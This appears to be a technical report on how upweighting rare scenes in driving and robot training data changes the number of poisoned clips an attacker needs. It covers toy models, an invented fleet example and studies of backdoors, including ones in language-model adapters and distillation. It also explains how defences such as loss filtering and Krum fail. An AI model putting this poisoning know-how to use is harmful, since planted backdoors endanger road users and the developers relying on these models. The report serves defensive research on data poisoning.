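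Much of the rest shows little interaction between road users. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) found that no other road user was moving in about half of a random sample of Waymo's logs. In another quarter, others were moving but not necessarily close enough to affect the car. In *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 10% of nuScenes scenes involve significant interaction between road users.

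The evidence for robot manipulation is less precise. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) warns that common operating conditions can overwhelm rare but safety-critical cases in robot data, so the number of recordings is a poor measure of coverage.

Collecting more driving data of the same kind does not solve the problem of rare scenarios. Bronstein and colleagues trained one planner (the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path) on more than 5 million ten-second clips and another on a random tenth of them. The first collided in 1.46% of test clips and the second in 1.50%, which is no real difference. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes driving models as still brittle in rare, dangerous scenes, even after developers enlarged the models and their datasets.

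### Two ways to add weight

Suppose that training draws sample i with probability q_i and multiplies its loss by v_i. On average, the sample's influence on the updates is proportional to

q_i × v_i.

Drawing a clip ten times as often has the same average effect as multiplying its loss by ten. But oversampling shows the model the clip ten times at normal weight, usually in ten different updates, while loss weighting shows it once at ten times the weight. This difference may matter for poisoning.

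The two factors can also cancel out. In one set of experiments, Bronstein and colleagues drew more often from high-loss groups of clips, then divided each clip's loss by the factor by which it was oversampled, so that on average the model still learned from the natural mix. They also tried weaker corrections. If training draws a group four times as often but halves the loss of its clips, those clips get only twice their natural weight. Counting only the extra draws can therefore overestimate the weight of rare clips.

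### Weighting clips by estimated difficulty

Developers have to find difficult clips before they can give them extra weight. Waymo tests new planning software by replaying recorded clips in simulation, with the software controlling the car. Bronstein and colleagues used the results to train a separate model that predicts, from the clip alone, how likely a planner is to cause a collision or near miss.

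They then sorted the training clips by predicted difficulty into ten equal groups and chose how often to draw from each group. Sampling each clip by its own score would have been too slow with so much data. The table shows how several sampling choices affected a planner that learned mainly by imitating recorded driving. The multipliers are derived from the published sampling weights, and "any failure" means a collision, leaving the road or leaving the route.

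| Training clips | Multiplier for the hardest tenth | Collisions | Any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest tenth only | 0 | 4.15% | 5.91% |
| Random tenth | 1 | 1.50% | 3.28% |
| Weights shift gradually towards hard clips | 1, rising to about 3.5 | 1.25% | 2.92% |
| Fixed weights favouring hard clips | 5.7 | 1.17% | 3.07% |
| Hardest tenth only | 10 | 1.23% | 3.10% |

All three ways of favouring hard clips reduced collisions, and the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance. The heavier weights worked best on the hardest test clips but did the same as or worse than random sampling on easy ones, because the planner had trained on too few easy clips. The gradual version had the fewest failures overall.

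Ding and colleagues, at Nvidia, used a different signal. They altered the recorded past movements of one car, predicted how the other road users would then move, and measured how much the predictions changed. A large change means that the road users strongly affect one another. They ranked all N clips by this score, from the most interactive to the least, and gave the clip with rank r a sampling weight of

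exp(−r/(τN)).

A smaller τ concentrates training on the top of the ranking. The planner improved on all four measures, including collisions, when τ was between 0.5 and 5. At 0.5, training draws the top clip about 2.3 times as often as under uniform sampling and the bottom clip about 0.3 times as often. At 5, the multipliers are only 1.1 and 0.9. Below 0.5, the planner overfitted to a few difficult scenes and got worse.

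Waymo's planner tolerated much larger multipliers, possibly because its dataset is larger. Each of the dataset's ten groups held about half a million clips, so even the hardest group was varied. nuScenes is far smaller, and giving extra weight to its most interactive scenes soon means repeating the same few.

Other methods use signals from the model being trained, the simplest of which is its loss on each clip. *Gradient-Based Data Valuation Improves Curriculum Learning for Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (2026) compared loss with scene features, such as how close other vehicles came, and with gradient similarity, which compares the changes that different clips would make to the model's parameters. Gradient similarity was the most effective and stable of the three.

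In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026), the software keeps a limited store of scored scenarios. It either replays stored scenarios, chosen by their scores and how long ago they last came up, or draws new ones at random. When the store is full, it discards the lowest-ranked scenarios, which then get no weight unless they come up again.

### Choosing the mixture of datasets

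Robot developers often combine datasets from different laboratories, robots and tasks, so they have to decide how much of each to use. A simple rule depends only on size. *π0* (2024), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, weights each combination of task and robot by

n^0.43,

where n is its number of samples. If one combination has a hundred times as many samples as another, training draws from it only about seven times as often. Each sample in the smaller one therefore comes up about 14 times as often as each sample in the larger one.

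Pipelines can also use error to set the mixture, but raw error is a poor guide when some of the data is noisy. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) illustrates this with two datasets. On the first, the loss is stuck at 0.90 because the demonstrations are inconsistent. On the second, it is 0.60, and a reference model has already reached 0.50. A rule that favours the highest loss would put all the weight on the first dataset, where no model can improve. A rule that follows the *excess loss*, the model's loss minus the reference model's, would favour the second, because the excess loss is 0.10 there and 0 on the first.

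*Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024) had earlier applied this idea to robot data. The method first trains a reference model on the datasets in their natural proportions. It then trains a second model, shifting weight at every step towards the datasets where that model's loss most exceeds the reference model's. Finally, it trains the policy on the datasets mixed according to the average of these weights.

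In a mixture of 11 datasets, Re-Mix raised the share of the Toto dataset 4.8-fold, from 3.4% to 16.3%, and halved the share of the Kuka dataset, from 24.9% to 12.1%. The Kuka data came from robots operating on their own, so its actions may be of lower quality. Hejna and colleagues report that these weights improved success on real robot arms by 38% on average over natural proportions and by 32% over weights chosen by experts. But they found no notable difference from uniform sampling when they applied the method to the scenes within a single large dataset.

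The method can also give data extra weight for the wrong reasons. Hejna and colleagues suspect that Toto gained weight because its actions are unusually distributed, which they say is not necessarily desirable. In a small test, they mixed real demonstrations with others whose actions they had replaced with random numbers. With one common way of rescaling the actions, the random data received 94% of the weight. Rescaling the actions so that both sets had the same average and spread cut this to 16%.

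Sima and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the search by using a small model to find the weights for larger ones. Their seven datasets ranged from 368 to 4,786 episodes. With natural proportions, the final policy succeeded 64.1% of the time on average. Giving every dataset an equal share, which multiplies the weight of each episode in the smallest dataset by 3.7, raised this to 68.4%, and the learned weights raised it to 76.2%. In the weakest category, success rose from 51.4% with equal shares to 68.5% with learned weights. Without the reference model, the weights shifted towards noisy data, and success in the weakest category was 54.2%.

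### Giving human corrections more weight

A person supervising a robot can take over when it is about to fail, which produces a recording of how to recover. These corrections are valuable but make up little of the data. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built a system called Sirius that gives them a fixed share of the training weight. The multiplier for each kind of data is

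target share / actual share.

The software weights corrections so that they make up 50% of the total training weight. If they are 5% of the samples, it multiplies their loss by 10, and if they are 1%, by 50. Original demonstrations keep their natural share, and the robot's routine actions make up the rest. The software gives zero weight to the 15 robot actions before each correction, which span about two seconds, because they probably include the mistake.

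In two simulated tasks, the policy did best with a target of 50%. Lower targets made too little use of the corrections, and Liu and colleagues think that higher ones left too little variety. They report gains of 8% in simulation and 27% on real robot arms over earlier methods. These figures don't isolate the effect of upweighting, because the strongest earlier method also gave corrections extra weight.

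*DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. It used the same 50% target to train a vision-language-action model that controls an arm and a five-fingered hand, and compared this with training on corrections without extra weight. After three rounds, the upweighted model pulled a tissue from a pack in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 16 for the other model, and picked up a soft toy in 13 of 20, compared with 4. The first difference could easily be chance, but the second probably isn't. On the toy task, even training on ordinary demonstrations worked better than corrections without extra weight, succeeding in 7 of 20 trials.

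Han and colleagues started with 60 demonstrations of about ten seconds each, and each round they added 20 corrections of about three seconds each. Corrections made up about 9% of the recording time after one round and 23% after three. If samples are proportional to recording time, the multiplier fell from 5.5 after the first round to 2.2 after the third.

*AutoIntervene* (2026) gives corrections from the latest round a fixed sampling weight and then adds them to the older data, so each correction has extra weight for only one round of training.

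Physical Intelligence has also tried an alternative to weighting. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, argue that weighting actions by their estimated quality in effect discards much of the data. They instead train on all of it and add a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", indicating whether an action was better than expected. In use, the model is given the positive label with its input. A separate model assigns most of the labels, but human corrections are always labelled positive, on the assumption that experts' corrections are always good.

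### Category weights and clip weights

Some of these methods give every sample in a category the same weight. In Sirius, for example, a correction that kept the robot from dropping a part gets the same weight as one that only nudged its arm. Other methods weight each clip by its own score, so two clips of the same junction can have very different weights. If the score comes from the model's current loss, a clip can lose its extra weight once the model has learned it, whereas a difficulty score calculated in advance stays the same.

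Pipelines can also use loss to weight whole categories. Re-Mix uses it to set one weight for each dataset, so every Toto demonstration gained equally, however ordinary it was. Waymo's method falls between weighting whole categories and weighting individual examples, because it gives each clip its own difficulty score but uses only ten different weights.

| Method | What shares a weight | What sets the weight | Largest multiplier over natural share |
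|---|---|---|---|
| *π0* | Task and robot combination | Number of samples | Depends on dataset sizes |
| Hejna and colleagues | Dataset | Excess loss | 4.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | Type of data, such as corrections | Fixed target share | 50% divided by actual share |
| Han and colleagues | Type of data, such as corrections | Fixed target share | About 5.5, falling to 2.2 |
| Bronstein and colleagues | A tenth of the clips | Predicted difficulty | About 3.5 to 10 |
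| Ding and colleagues | Nothing: each clip has its own | Rank by interaction | About 2.3 in the useful range |

The rules also have different effects when a category grows. Under a fixed target of 50%, doubling the corrections from 5% to 10% of the data halves their multiplier, so their total weight stays the same. Under the *π0* rule, doubling the samples in a combination raises its weight relative to the others by about 35%. When each clip has its own score, the category's total weight depends on the new clips' scores.

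Most known multipliers are small compared with the rarity of the most dangerous scenes. Multiplying Waymo's 0.03% by ten would bring it to only 0.3% of training samples, and reaching 10% would take a multiplier of more than 300. Developers might use multipliers that large for narrow categories, but the evidence comes mainly from research models. Bronstein and colleagues, for example, tested an experimental planner, so their weights aren't evidence of what Waymo uses for its robotaxis. Sima and colleagues say that the recipes industrial robotics laboratories use to select and mix data are neither public nor reproducible, although the exponent in *π0* is a partial exception.

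## Does extra weight on rare scenarios lower the number of poisoned samples needed?

When a pipeline draws a rare scene a hundred times as often, it also draws any poisoned clip of that scene a hundred times as often. Whether an attacker then needs fewer clips depends mainly on whether the clean clips that also gain weight show the correct response to the same cue. No published experiment on driving or robot data appears to have changed the weight of a rare scenario while holding the poison fixed, so the evidence comes from theory and experiments on text, photographs and tables of personal data.

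### A multiplier in the toy model

In the toy model with one weight, a trigger that never appears in clean data gave w = m/(m + λ). If training counts each poisoned sample k times, km replaces m:

w = km/(km + λ).

The attacker then needs only 1/k as many distinct samples. With λ = 10, for example, reaching w = 0.9 takes 90 samples at their natural weight, or 9 at ten times that weight.

If the software averages the loss over the dataset, w becomes km/(km + λN). Multiplying the poison's weight by k then has the same effect on w as shrinking the dataset by a factor of k. Drawing Carlini and Terzis's 75 patched pictures two or three times as often might therefore have kept their backdoor strong in datasets of two and three million pairs, although they didn't test this.

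Even a small multiplier could matter where the success rate rises steeply with the number of poisoned samples. In one series of runs in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the attack succeeded 1.7% of the time with 10 poisoned samples and 100% of the time with 25. If repeating a sample worked as well as adding a new one, a multiplier of 2.5 would have given 10 samples the same effect as 25.

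Competing clean data changes the result. If c clean samples contain the same cue and get the same multiplier,

w = km/(km + kc + λ).

As k grows, λ stops mattering and w approaches m/(m + c), the poisoned share of the samples that contain the cue. Extra weight can raise w to that ceiling but no further. The ceiling itself moves only if the poison and the clean samples get different multipliers, k_p and k_c:

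w = k_p m/(k_p m + k_c c + λ).

### An invented fleet

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the formulas. Suppose a fleet of cars has sent back 10 million clips, including 2,000 clean clips of an overturned lorry and 20 poisoned ones in which the recorded response is wrong. The scene makes up about 0.02% of the clips, and the developers raise it to 2% of draws, so k is about 100. The table shows the results over 10 million draws.

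| Weighting | Draws of the scene | Poison exposures | Poisoned share of the scene's draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,020 | 20 | 1% |
| Whole scene raised to 2% | 200,000 | about 2,000 | 1% |
| Scene raised to 2%, with ten times as much weight on each poisoned clip as on each clean one | 200,000 | about 18,000 | 9% |
| Only the clean clips raised | 200,000 | 20 | 0.01% |

If the attacker wants the car to respond wrongly to every overturned lorry, the poisoned clips have to override the clean clips of the same scene. Upweighting the whole scene increases the weight of both by the same factor, which leaves the poison's share at 1%. In the toy model, w can't rise above 0.01, so the attack fails with or without upweighting.

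Now suppose the attacker wants the car to respond wrongly only when the lorry carries a certain marking, which none of the 2,000 clean clips shows. The clean clips no longer offset the poisoned ones, so the backdoor's strength depends on the number of exposures. If each exposure closes 1% of the remaining gap between w and 1, then 20 exposures bring w to 0.18 and 2,000 bring it almost to 1. Upweighting the rare scene would therefore turn a weak backdoor into a strong one even if the attacker added no more clips.

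The case in the last row could arise if the software finds rare scenes by their labels. A poisoned clip of an overturned lorry, falsely labelled "clear road", would not count as a rare scene, so upweighting would apply only to the clean clips and would protect the model.

### What is a repeated clip worth?

A multiplier of 100 has its full effect only if drawing the same clip again improves the model as much as drawing a new one. Research on language-model pretraining suggests this is nearly true at first. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) compared repeated and fresh text in models with 23 million to 361 million parameters. In a second pass, repeated text was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. With eight passes, its value fell to about 65% in the runs with the most training data per parameter, and to zero or below in those with the least.

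*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that, in linear regression, early passes over a dataset help almost as much as new data, but the benefit levels off, sooner for smaller datasets. This is a reason to doubt that repeating 20 clips many times could have the same effect as training on 2,000 distinct ones.

A simple formula from earlier work, which *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes, treats n samples on their r-th use as worth

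nδ^(r−1)

fresh ones, where δ is less than 1. The total can never exceed n/(1 − δ). If δ were 0.9, the 20 poisoned lorry clips, drawn about 100 times each, would be worth about 200 fresh clips, so the multiplier would in effect be 10.

Too much repetition can also do harm. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, the loss eventually rose when the researchers repeated the same data too often, contrary to the formula. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that overfitting made each extra pass more harmful than the one before.

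These studies measured how well models predict new text, which is more than a backdoor requires. An attacker may need the model to learn only one narrow association, and repetition works well for that, at least for a while. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that models learned new facts faster from exact duplicates than from paraphrases, but sooner lost the ability to apply them.

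*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested how well a 4-billion-parameter model retained invented facts. After learning twenty facts one after another, the model was asked about the first nineteen. It answered 36.8% of the questions correctly if it had learned from varied examples, but only 2.9% if it had learned from repeated statements. A backdoor that depends on a few heavily repeated clips might therefore fade faster between rounds of fleet learning than one built from many different clips.

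Upweighting poisoned samples exposes the model to them more often but doesn't add variety, which also helps a backdoor form. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that poisoned pictures from many classes worked significantly better than the same number from one class. The researchers suggest that the model learns the trigger better when it appears in varied pictures that all have the same false label.

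Some experiments have tested repeating the poison itself. Wan and colleagues found that the same 100 poisoned samples had a much stronger effect after ten training passes than after two. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) reports a similar result for on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns to match a teacher model's word probabilities. With 10 poisoned samples (1% of the data), the backdoor in a 3-billion-parameter student almost never worked after eight passes but worked about 67% of the time after sixteen.

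Repetition didn't always help. When a 7-billion-parameter student had a teacher of the same size, the success rate reached only 27%, with most of the increase in the last two passes. When teacher and student differed in size, it stayed near zero. The extra passes also repeated the clean data, whereas upweighting a rare scene mainly repeats that scene. The results show that more exposures can make up for a low poison count, but not how many extra exposures offset each missing poisoned sample.

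### Extra draws or a larger loss?

In the toy model, drawing a clip more often has nearly the same effect as multiplying its loss. If each ordinary exposure closes 1% of the gap, drawing 20 poisoned samples ten times each brings w to 0.87, and drawing them once each with ten times the loss brings it to 0.88.

Real networks may respond differently. If a backdoor needs a certain number of successive updates, as Souly and colleagues suspect, ten ordinary updates should work better than one large update. Many training programs also limit the size of a single update, which would further reduce the effect of a large loss multiplier.

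Raising the poison's share of the data may not help by itself. Pallakonda and colleagues found a threshold below which their backdoor failed even when poison made up nearly half of the dataset, so upweighting would have to help by adding updates or making them larger.

Loss multipliers can also lose their effect during long training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights changed a deep network's behaviour early on, but mattered less as training continued if the network could fit all its training data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same decline on CIFAR-10 photographs.

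The toy model behaves similarly when nothing competes with the trigger. If λ is zero, nothing opposes the poison, so w is 1 for any k and the multiplier affects only how fast the model learns. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large weights restored some of the multiplier's effect, as a positive λ does in the formula.

When clean and poisoned clips conflict, a deep network can behave differently from the toy model. A single parameter in the toy model cannot fit both a clean lorry clip and a poisoned one, but a large network may memorise each clip by some incidental detail, such as the weather. After enough training, it could fit all 2,020 clips however they are weighted, and a tenfold weighting advantage for the poison might then have little effect on its behaviour in new scenes. Such memorisation is less likely when developers train on a very large dataset for only a few passes.

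### Wrong examples among right ones

If clean clips counteract poisoned ones, the number of poisoned clips an attacker needs should depend on the number of clean ones. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of attack without a trigger. They divided datasets into groups of similar samples, then tried to make a model misclassify one group without affecting its predictions on the others. Their simplest method added mislabeled samples resembling the targeted group.

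The amount of poison was set relative to the group's size. The table shows the average rise in error rate, in percentage points, across the five worst-affected groups.

| Data and model | Poison half the group's size | Equal to it | Twice its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, small network | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, large network | 29 | 62 | 63 |
| Faces, large network | 24 | 39 | 43 |
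| Film reviews, language model | 4 | 13 | 30 |

The groups were small, so the attacks needed few poisoned pictures overall. For the large CIFAR-10 network, the five groups averaged about 180 pictures in a training set of 25,000, so using as many poisoned pictures as there were in a group meant poisoning less than 1% of the dataset. The attacks raised the error rate on other pictures by only about 1.3 points.

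But even the smallest attack added one poisoned sample for every two clean ones. At that ratio, the invented fleet's attacker would need 1,000 poisoned lorry clips instead of 20. Jagielski and colleagues did not test smaller ratios. The average damage across all groups would also be lower than the damage to the five worst. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that groups still differed widely in vulnerability under stronger attacks, so no single ratio will hold for every rare scene.

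Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on defences. It applies to a learner that decides how to classify each group only from that group's samples. If the smallest group is reasonably large and makes up a share α of a dataset of n samples, some attack with fewer than 2αn poisoned samples will almost certainly succeed. For the lorry scene, that means fewer than about 4,000 clips, twice the number of clean ones. Like the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the theorem ties the required poison to the number of relevant clean samples, and giving all of those samples the same extra weight doesn't change their number.

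Carefully designed poison can succeed at much lower ratios. In the Nightshade experiments on image generators, Shan and colleagues needed optimised samples equal to about 2% of the related clean data. For 2,000 clean lorry clips, that would be 40 poisoned ones, twice as many as in the example. Image generators are very different from driving models, but the result is a reason not to treat the toy model's ceiling as a safe limit.

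### Rare inputs in federated learning

Experiments on federated learning show the effect of competing data more directly. In federated learning, each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the updated model, instead of the recordings, to a server that averages the updates. Fleet learning with a central dataset also depends on data from many machines, but it gathers that data in one place.

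In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) chose rare inputs that a model would normally classify correctly, then trained it to misclassify them. In one experiment, they labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks and used CIFAR-10, which contains no planes with that airline's markings. Across five image and text tasks, they could plant such backdoors when attackers controlled 0.5% to 1% of the devices.

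They then gave some of the rare examples to honest users, with the correct labels. The attacker held all the rare examples in one set of runs, half in another and a tenth in a third. On every task, the attack weakened as honest users held more of these examples, probably because their training erased what the attacker had taught the model. The attack was still fairly strong when each side held half.

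That agrees with the toy model, in which competing samples lower w gradually. But the attacker's influence also depended on how often the server selected the attacker's device and how it averaged the updates, so these ratios can't be converted directly into numbers of clips.

Driving data also gives some support. Chen and colleagues added recordings of correct driving to their poison and showed that clean clips of closely related scenes can limit how far a backdoor spreads. A pipeline that upweights a whole category would give more weight to those clips as well as to the poison.

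### When small groups get an equal say

The closest test of upweighting under attack comes from fairness research. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Some models had to satisfy equalised odds, which requires similar error rates across racial groups among people with the same true outcome. This requirement gives samples in small groups more influence, though not by a fixed multiplier.

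The attacker wanted to lower overall accuracy and could add samples equal to up to 20% of the clean data. Models trained under the fairness rule lost much more accuracy than ordinary models. At 20%, they did little better than a model that always gave the same answer. Tighter rules led to larger losses, even when the attacker could only choose which correctly labelled samples to add.

Most of the strongest poison was in the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the less common outcome. Ordinary models gave almost none of these samples the labels they had in the poisoned data. Models under a tight fairness rule gave those labels to about 20% of the samples when the poison equaled 10% of the clean data, and to almost 40% when there was twice as much poison. Matching error rates across groups also made those models less accurate for the majority.

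*FR-Train* (2020) likewise found that flipping labels alone could harm a fairness method. The models were small and trained on tabular data, and the attackers in Chang and colleagues' study knew the clean training set. The poisoned shares were also much larger than 20 clips in 10 million.

The principle could still apply to an attacker who wants to damage a driving model in general. In the invented fleet, upweighting the lorry scene raises the poison's share of all draws from 0.0002% to 0.02%. An attacker who can contribute only a few clips has good reason to put them in a category that developers upweight.

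### When weights follow the loss

So far, the poisoned and clean clips have mostly had the same multiplier. Rules that give more weight to high-loss samples can give poisoned clips a larger multiplier than clean ones, because a wrong label tends to produce a high loss.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) studies an extreme form of such training, called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). One version trains only on the worst-fitting fraction α of the samples and multiplies the weight of each by 1/α. If α is 10%, the worst-fitting tenth of the data gets ten times its normal weight.

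The lorry example shows why this could help an attacker. Suppose the model already handles 1,800 of the 2,000 clean clips well, so training no longer uses them. The 20 poisoned clips would then make up 9% of the clips the model learns from in that scene, up from 1%. If the model handled all the clean clips well, it would learn only from the poisoned ones until it began to get clean clips wrong.

Zhai and colleagues trained models on a small dataset of criminal records. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) worked well after they removed 1,000 samples that fitted poorly. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training suffered only slightly, while DRO became much less accurate and less stable. Random errors are not a deliberate attack, and 20% is a very large share, but the experiment shows that focusing on high-loss samples can magnify the effect of wrong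 labels.

Similar evidence comes from robot data, where a loss-based rule gave most of the weight to random actions until Hejna and colleagues rescaled those actions.

Whether poisoned samples keep their extra weight depends on how quickly the model learns them. Researchers study this by counting *forgetting events*, in which a model gets a training sample right and later gets it wrong. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) found that about 62% of poisoned samples had no forgetting events. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026), no poisoned sample had more than two.

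Once a model has learned a trigger, it usually fits most of the poisoned samples. Their loss then falls, and a rule that weights samples by current loss no longer gives them extra weight, but the backdoor is already in place. Poison without a trigger may keep its high loss, and therefore its extra weight, for longer because the clean clips continue to conflict with it.

The samples that models forget most often also seem to matter most to the attack. In the 2023 experiments, removing the least-forgotten poisoned samples barely reduced the attack's success, as long as the researchers removed less than 60% of them. A rule that favours high loss would give extra weight to the hard samples that remained.

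Scores calculated in advance should be less risky if they depend only on the scene, because a clean lorry clip and a poisoned one would then score the same, whatever action each recorded. A score that compares the recorded action with the model's prediction would give more weight to the poisoned clip.

### Can developers filter out the highest losses?

Zhai and colleagues proposed a remedy, DORO, that ignores the highest losses in each batch and concentrates on the next highest. They tested it on the task of recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Ordinary training was 95.0% accurate on average but only 53.9% accurate in the worst-performing group. DRO raised the worst group's accuracy to 66.4%, and DORO raised it to 72.2%.

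It is hard to choose how many samples DORO should ignore. In one set of tests, accuracy in the worst group peaked when DORO ignored 0.5% of the samples and fell when it ignored more. In a dataset of 10 million clips, 0.5% is 50,000, about 25 times the number of lorry clips. If the model performed poorly on all the lorry clips, the filter could discard the entire rare scene along with the poison.

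*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's filter can fail even in the simple problem of estimating an average from contaminated data. The filter also stops removing poisoned samples once the model fits them well.

Other automated defences also handle rare data poorly. Wang and colleagues tested Krum, which protects federated learning by selecting the update most similar to the others. Krum blocked some attacks on rare inputs, but it never selected an update from any user who had pictures of Southwest planes, including honest users with correct labels. Removing honest examples of a rare scene leaves less clean data to counteract any poison that gets through.

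Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, found that detection methods can fail when some classes are much rarer than others. They put a trigger on handwritten digits from rare classes and labelled them as the most common class. A method that looks for clusters in the model's internal responses found 61.8% of the poison when the common class was twice the size of the rare ones, but only 0.1% when it was 200 times their size. At a ratio of 100, another method found all the poison but also flagged 84.3% of the clean samples.

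The attack became more successful as the imbalance grew, even with the number of poisoned samples fixed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model's bias towards the common class. Giving the rare classes more weight might make this attack harder, because the poisoned digits carry the common class's label and wouldn't gain weight.

### Human review and more clean examples

People may also review rare clips more closely, as in the human review of Waymo's WOD-E2E scenes. A small team could watch all 2,020 lorry clips in the invented fleet. If the team caught 90% of the poisoned ones, an attacker would have to plant 200 to get 20 into training.

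This protection could easily outweigh a moderate multiplier, but no published study appears to have measured how often reviewers of rare driving clips catch poisoned ones. Reviewers would easily spot a car driving towards an overturned lorry, but would find it much harder to notice that the car brakes slightly late or that the lorry has a small marking on it.

Attackers can also try to exploit the selection process. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked active learning, in which software chooses the samples that people should label. They altered inputs to make the model uncertain about them, so the software was more likely to choose them. The labels were correct, and the researchers report that human annotators could not detect the changes. With a poisoning budget of 0.5% to 1%, their backdoors succeeded up to 94% of the time.

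A pipeline that searches for difficult driving clips might have the same weakness. The attacker would still need the same number of poisoned samples in the training set, but would have to plant fewer to reach that number.

Jagielski and colleagues, whose theorem applies only to defences without human input, suggest that people could also build a varied, carefully labelled test set to reveal when a model has become worse on a particular group. Such a test set would expose an attack on all overturned lorries if the developers included that scene, but it would miss a backdoor triggered by a marking absent from the test clips.

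Collecting more clean examples of the scene would reduce both the poison's share of the scene and the extra weight on each poisoned clip. Suppose the developers find 18,000 more clean lorry clips and keep the scene at 2% of draws. The poison's share falls from 1% to 0.1%. The multiplier falls from about 100 to 10, so the 20 poisoned clips get about 200 exposures instead of 2,000. An attacker would need about ten times as many clips to restore either figure. Drawing the original 2,000 clean clips more often would not have this effect if the poisoned clips gained the same weight.
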